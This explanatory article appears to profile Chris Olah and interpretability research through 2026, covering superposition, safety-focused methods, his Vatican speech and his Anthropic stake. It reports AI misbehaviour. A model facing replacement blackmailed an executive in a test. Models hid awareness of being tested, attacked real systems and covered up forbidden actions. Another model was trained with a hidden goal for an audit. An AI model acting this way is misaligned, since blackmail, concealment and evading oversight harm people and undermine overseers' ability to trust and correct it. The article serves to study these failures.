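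The team estimated that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are cases where it worked. The diagrams don't show how attention heads choose which tokens to draw on, and some of the computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. Even a short prompt could take a person hours to analyse.

### Was superposition the wrong diagnosis?

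By late 2025 some leading researchers doubted that complete understanding was a sensible goal. One was Neel Nanda, a core author of the 2021 transformer paper who now led Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In March his team had reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in prompts. Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, summarized Nanda as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead".

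In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe, with measurable tests of progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda based his case partly on Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet could tell that it was being tested, where simply adding a chosen direction to the model's activations had worked better than complex methods.

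Other researchers kept the larger goal. *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, from November 2025, describes models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has few connections. Its authors hope to eventually train a fully understandable model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of Olah's closest former collaborators, raised a more basic challenge. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that he and Olah had misread the evidence that first suggested superposition. In 2019 they had found the circuit in which InceptionV1's car feature seems to spread into neurons for dogs. They assumed the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and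 that he knows of no second published circuit of the right kind.

He has also changed his mind about the neuron that responds to cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks it responds to a V shape common to both. He and Olah had argued in 2020 that cats and cars had nothing relevant in common.

In his main experiment, he retrained InceptionV1 with later design improvements but the same size and training data. In the last layer, 99–100% of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's. He repeated this across a 300-fold range of network sizes and found that smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated features. This is good evidence that a network can do the task without mixing unrelated features.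 It's weaker evidence about the original network, because its design was different. However, Cammarata also retrained the original design and found that its messiest neurons had grown gradually into related areas.

He makes a similar claim about language models. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures of jobs can be explained by the neuron's history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata says the percentages are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job.

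Reactions were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda also disputed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

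Goodfire followed in November with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which argues that only a few neurons matter at a time, and that people can describe them briefly and predict when they will activate. In one model, keeping only the strongest 8% or so of neurons in the tested parts increased prediction error by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same standard to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more of them in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. So even if people can understand every neuron, explaining one answer from a large model may still involve a very large number of them.

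Olah doesn't seem to have replied to the essay in public, but other researchers at Anthropic reached partly similar conclusions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at how a neuron affects a model's output as well as what activates it. An active neuron in an MLP layer adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the information passing through the model. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

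One neuron in an open Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This partly reconciles the old evidence with the new, because it shows that a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have one simple effect. It doesn't rule out superposition, since a network could spread a feature across many neurons that each seem interpretable.

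In a second article, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety. Single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Single neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

The mathematics of the toy model is sound whoever turns out to be right, but Cammarata has put in doubt how much real networks use superposition, and therefore how much researchers need autoencoders to undo it. His essay makes the early examples look much weaker than they did in 2020. Before it appeared, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June still called sparse autoencoders valuable and presented a new variety.

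### A shift towards present-day safety

One of the team's newer methods explains a model's activations without listing its features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary English and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Olah is not a co-author. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method helped reveal cases where the model's activations indicated that it was in a test, although its output didn't mention this. The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

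In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey confirmed that the team's priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team had mainly pursued a complete understanding of neural networks by breaking them into readable parts. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons come largely from how recent models have behaved. Claude and other models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To find out why, investigators often need to know what was happening inside the model when it acted, and the team has put significant effort into these investigations.

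Reading a model's written reasoning may also become a less reliable way to catch problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitoring will have to use their activations. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour, and it continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

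## What is his role today, and what does he argue in public?

Olah leads interpretability research at Anthropic. The latest evidence dates from 26 October 2026, when the company published its stock market filing. Lichtenberg (2026) reviewed the filing in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* and listed Olah as "interpretability research lead". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) used the same title in June in *Who is Chris Olah?* The December post on the team's new priorities carries Lindsey's name, but that doesn't show that anyone has replaced Olah.

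Much of what he says in public is about how anyone could know that a model is safe and who should keep watch on the companies that build it.

### Safe, or only apparently safe

In 2024, TIME put Olah on its TIME100 AI list of the most influential people in the field. He told the magazine that if people could really understand these systems, they might be able to say when models are actually safe "or whether they just appear safe" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez).

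A safety test records only what a model does during the test, so it can't distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well because it has recognised the test. Their activations should differ, because only the second model uses the fact that it's being tested to decide how to act. This is why it mattered that Anthropic's researchers could find signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's activations even when its output didn't mention being tested.

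Olah told TIME that realizing this hope would take "a lot of progress". "Toy Models of Superposition", a 2022 paper of which he was the last author, describes some of that progress. To be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, it helps to be able to list every feature the model has, because only then can you start to rule out whole types of circuit. The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet gave a very incomplete list, with no features for about 40% of London's boroughs.

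In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Olah discussed a second gap. Features and circuits are tiny parts of a model, but safety questions usually concern the behaviour of the whole. He hoped researchers would find larger structures, just as anatomists can describe a heart without listing its cells.

He has also long expected a model's capability to affect how easily people can understand it. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) reports his guess that models become easier to understand as they approach human ability, because they learn the same clear concepts people use. Beyond that point, their concepts may become increasingly alien. If he is right, interpretability could work less well as models surpass human ability, when people need it most.

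Neel Nanda made the most direct objection in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He argued that it is very hard to prove a negative with tools that leave part of a model unexplained, because they may miss the dangerous part. Nanda still wanted interpretability as one safeguard among several, and pointed out that testing a model from the outside also has serious weaknesses.

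The value of an inspection depends on how much the tools miss. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 models contain a dangerous mechanism, and that an inspection finds it 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Then 940 models pass, and 40 of those, or about 4%, are dangerous. That is better than 10%, but passing doesn't prove that a model is safe. If the inspection finds 99% of dangerous mechanisms, only 1 of the 901 models that pass is dangerous. But nobody knows the true detection rate, because nobody has a complete list of what there is to find.

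Researchers can get a rough idea by planting a problem. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the goal, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. The result is encouraging, but four teams and one planted goal are a small sample, and a goal that arose by accident might be harder to find.

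Interpretability can therefore already provide good evidence that a particular model is unsafe. Olah's larger hope is that it could also show that a model is safe. That would require a complete understanding of the model, which no one has come close to, and his team now puts less of its effort into reaching it.

### The speech at the Vatican

Olah reached his largest audience on 25 May 2026, when Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on AI. Olah, an atheist raised as an evangelical Christian, sat beside the Pope and gave a short speech. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah’s remarks at Pope Leo’s event for encyclical* (2026) notes that it was unclear why Anthropic was the only company given this opportunity.

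In *Address by Christopher Olah*, Olah (2026) began with the incentives on AI companies, including his own. They need to make money and stay at the frontier of research, and they face geopolitical pressure and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition". He believed that many people in the industry sincerely intend to do the right thing, but said these incentives will always influence them. He argued that the world therefore needs people outside the companies who pay close attention and are willing to say hard things.

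He then argued that computer scientists can't settle the questions about AI by themselves, because of what AI models are. He said engineers understand an aeroplane because they designed every part of it, whereas AI models are "grown" on a huge inheritance of human thought and speech, and remain partly mysterious even to the people who train them. The contrast is fair for the models' weights, but it plays down how much the makers decide, including the network's design, the training data and the behaviour they reward. In the Vatican's copy of the speech, the structure on which models grow is "modeled after the brain". Anthropic's copy, *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, has "roughly modeled", which is more accurate.

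Olah compared making a model to bringing a fictional character to life, and said that such characters now talk to people and have jobs. In his view, building the machinery takes mathematics and programming, but which character to choose and how it should treat the world are questions for the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large.

He asked the Church to help with three questions in particular:

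- **The global poor.** AI may displace human labour on a very large scale, and supporting the people affected would then be "a moral imperative of historic proportions". Olah worries that most discussion overlooks a harder problem. A few wealthy countries do most AI development, and no mechanism exists for sharing the gains with the rest of the world.
- **Human flourishing.** If AI models are going to be everywhere, what would a good life look like for people and families? Parents already worry about their children's minds, and workers about their jobs. He said that a laboratory can't answer this, and that religious traditions have thought about such questions for millennia.
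- **The nature of AI models.** His team keeps finding things inside models that are "mysterious, even unsettling". He listed structures that mirror results from human neuroscience, evidence of introspection, and internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He said he doesn't know what this means.

He closed by asking religious communities, civil society, scholars and governments to look closely at AI, push events in a better direction, and tell the companies when they are failing.

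### What the studies of introspection and emotion found

Olah named no studies in the speech, but Anthropic had published two that fit his description. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether a model can notice a change to its own activations. The main experiment worked like this:

1. Find the pattern of activations that stands for a concept. For shouting, say, compare the model's activations on a text in capital letters with those on the same text in ordinary letters.
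2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought into its activations, and ask whether it notices one.
3. Add the pattern to the activations while the model answers. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought and also names the right concept.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 did best. With the most favourable settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, and in 100 trials without an injection it never reported one. Lucky guessing can't explain this, because the model could have named any concept. It also couldn't have inferred the concept from its own earlier words, because in the successful trials it often reported the thought before writing anything that revealed the concept.

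In another experiment, Lindsey made the model output an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it tended to say it had meant the word and make up a reason for it. So the model seems to check its earlier activations when it judges what it meant to write, but the reason it gives can still be false.

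Four failures out of five is a poor record for anyone who wants to rely on a model's account of itself. The injections are also artificial, and a fairly simple mechanism for detecting unusual activations might explain part of the result. "Evidence of introspection" is a fair description if introspection means only that a model's reports sometimes depend on its internal states in the right way.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) is a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of activations that matched each emotion. The patterns also appeared in other situations that fit the emotions. For example, as the dose of a painkiller that a user claimed to have taken increased, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger and the one for "calm" grew weaker.

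The patterns also affected the model's behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, and fell to zero when they strengthened "calm". As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, these changes in behaviour are much stronger evidence of what the patterns do than their labels are.

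As the researchers made clear, none of this shows that Claude feels anything. Claude needs patterns for emotions, as it does for deception, just to follow a story, and the same ones activate for fictional characters as for the assistant. They mostly follow the emotion relevant to the current passage, so they aren't much like a lasting mood. Olah's word "functionally" is important because the study supports the claim that these states influence Claude's behaviour somewhat as emotions influence a person's, but neither experiment could test whether there is any experience behind them.

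### Outside critics and a stake in the company

Some of the coverage was admiring. The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* reported that no leader of a major AI company had argued on such a large platform that frontier AI development can't be left to the companies doing it. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasted Olah with the investor Marc Andreessen, who in 2023 had listed "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as parts of a campaign against technology.

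Critics accused Anthropic of "Vatican-washing", or borrowing the Church's moral authority to improve its image. Others observed that Olah had differed with the encyclical about what AI is. In his speech, he raised the possibility that models have something like an inner life, and this part drew most directly on his own research.

The charge of image-making has some merit, because Olah's admission did Anthropic little harm. He named no decision that the company had got wrong. His speech is also milder than Quiroz-Gutierrez's description of it as a warning that outsiders must supervise the industry. Olah asked for critics and moral voices, and for governments to pay attention and push, but he didn't propose any law, inspection or power to stop a company. Nor did he offer to let critics examine Claude's internals. Anthropic decides who may examine the model's weights, and if Olah is right that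 behaviour alone can't show whether a model is safe, outsiders without that access can't check whether Claude is safe.

Lichtenberg reports that Olah held 242,882,420 Anthropic shares on 30 September 2026, including about 2.8 million stock options and stock units. This was roughly 1.4% of the company, and the other six founders held similar amounts. In November, Anthropic (2026) priced its listing at $83 a share and announced that existing shareholders would sell 23,648,646 shares. That total is exactly seven times 3,378,378, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, reports that each founder sold about 3.38 million shares for some $280 million.

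The sale left Olah with about 239.5 million shares, worth just under $20 billion at the offer price. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a price of about $85 on the afternoon of 20 November, the day after trading began. At that price, Olah's shares were worth about $20.4 billion.

All seven founders have pledged 80% of their personal Anthropic equity to philanthropic causes. The pledge is voluntary and, according to the company's filing, not legally binding. If Olah fulfills it, and it applies to everything he now holds, he would give away about 192 million shares and keep about 48 million, worth some $4 billion at the offer price. The pledge greatly reduces what he personally stands to gain from Anthropic's success, but he still has reason to want a higher share price, since it would also mean more money for the causes he supports.

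He has power in the company as well as money. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company whose only initial members are Olah and the other six founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, so other shareholders can't outvote it. The main formal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic and can generally elect and remove a majority of its directors. The Trust isn't quite the outside scrutiny Olah asked for in Rome, because Anthropic created it, but its trustees have a power over directors that he didn't ask for there.

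Olah's stake in Anthropic is a good reason to discount any assurance from him that the company is behaving well, but not to dismiss his argument about incentives, which applies to him as much as to anyone and would be just as sound if a critic had made it.
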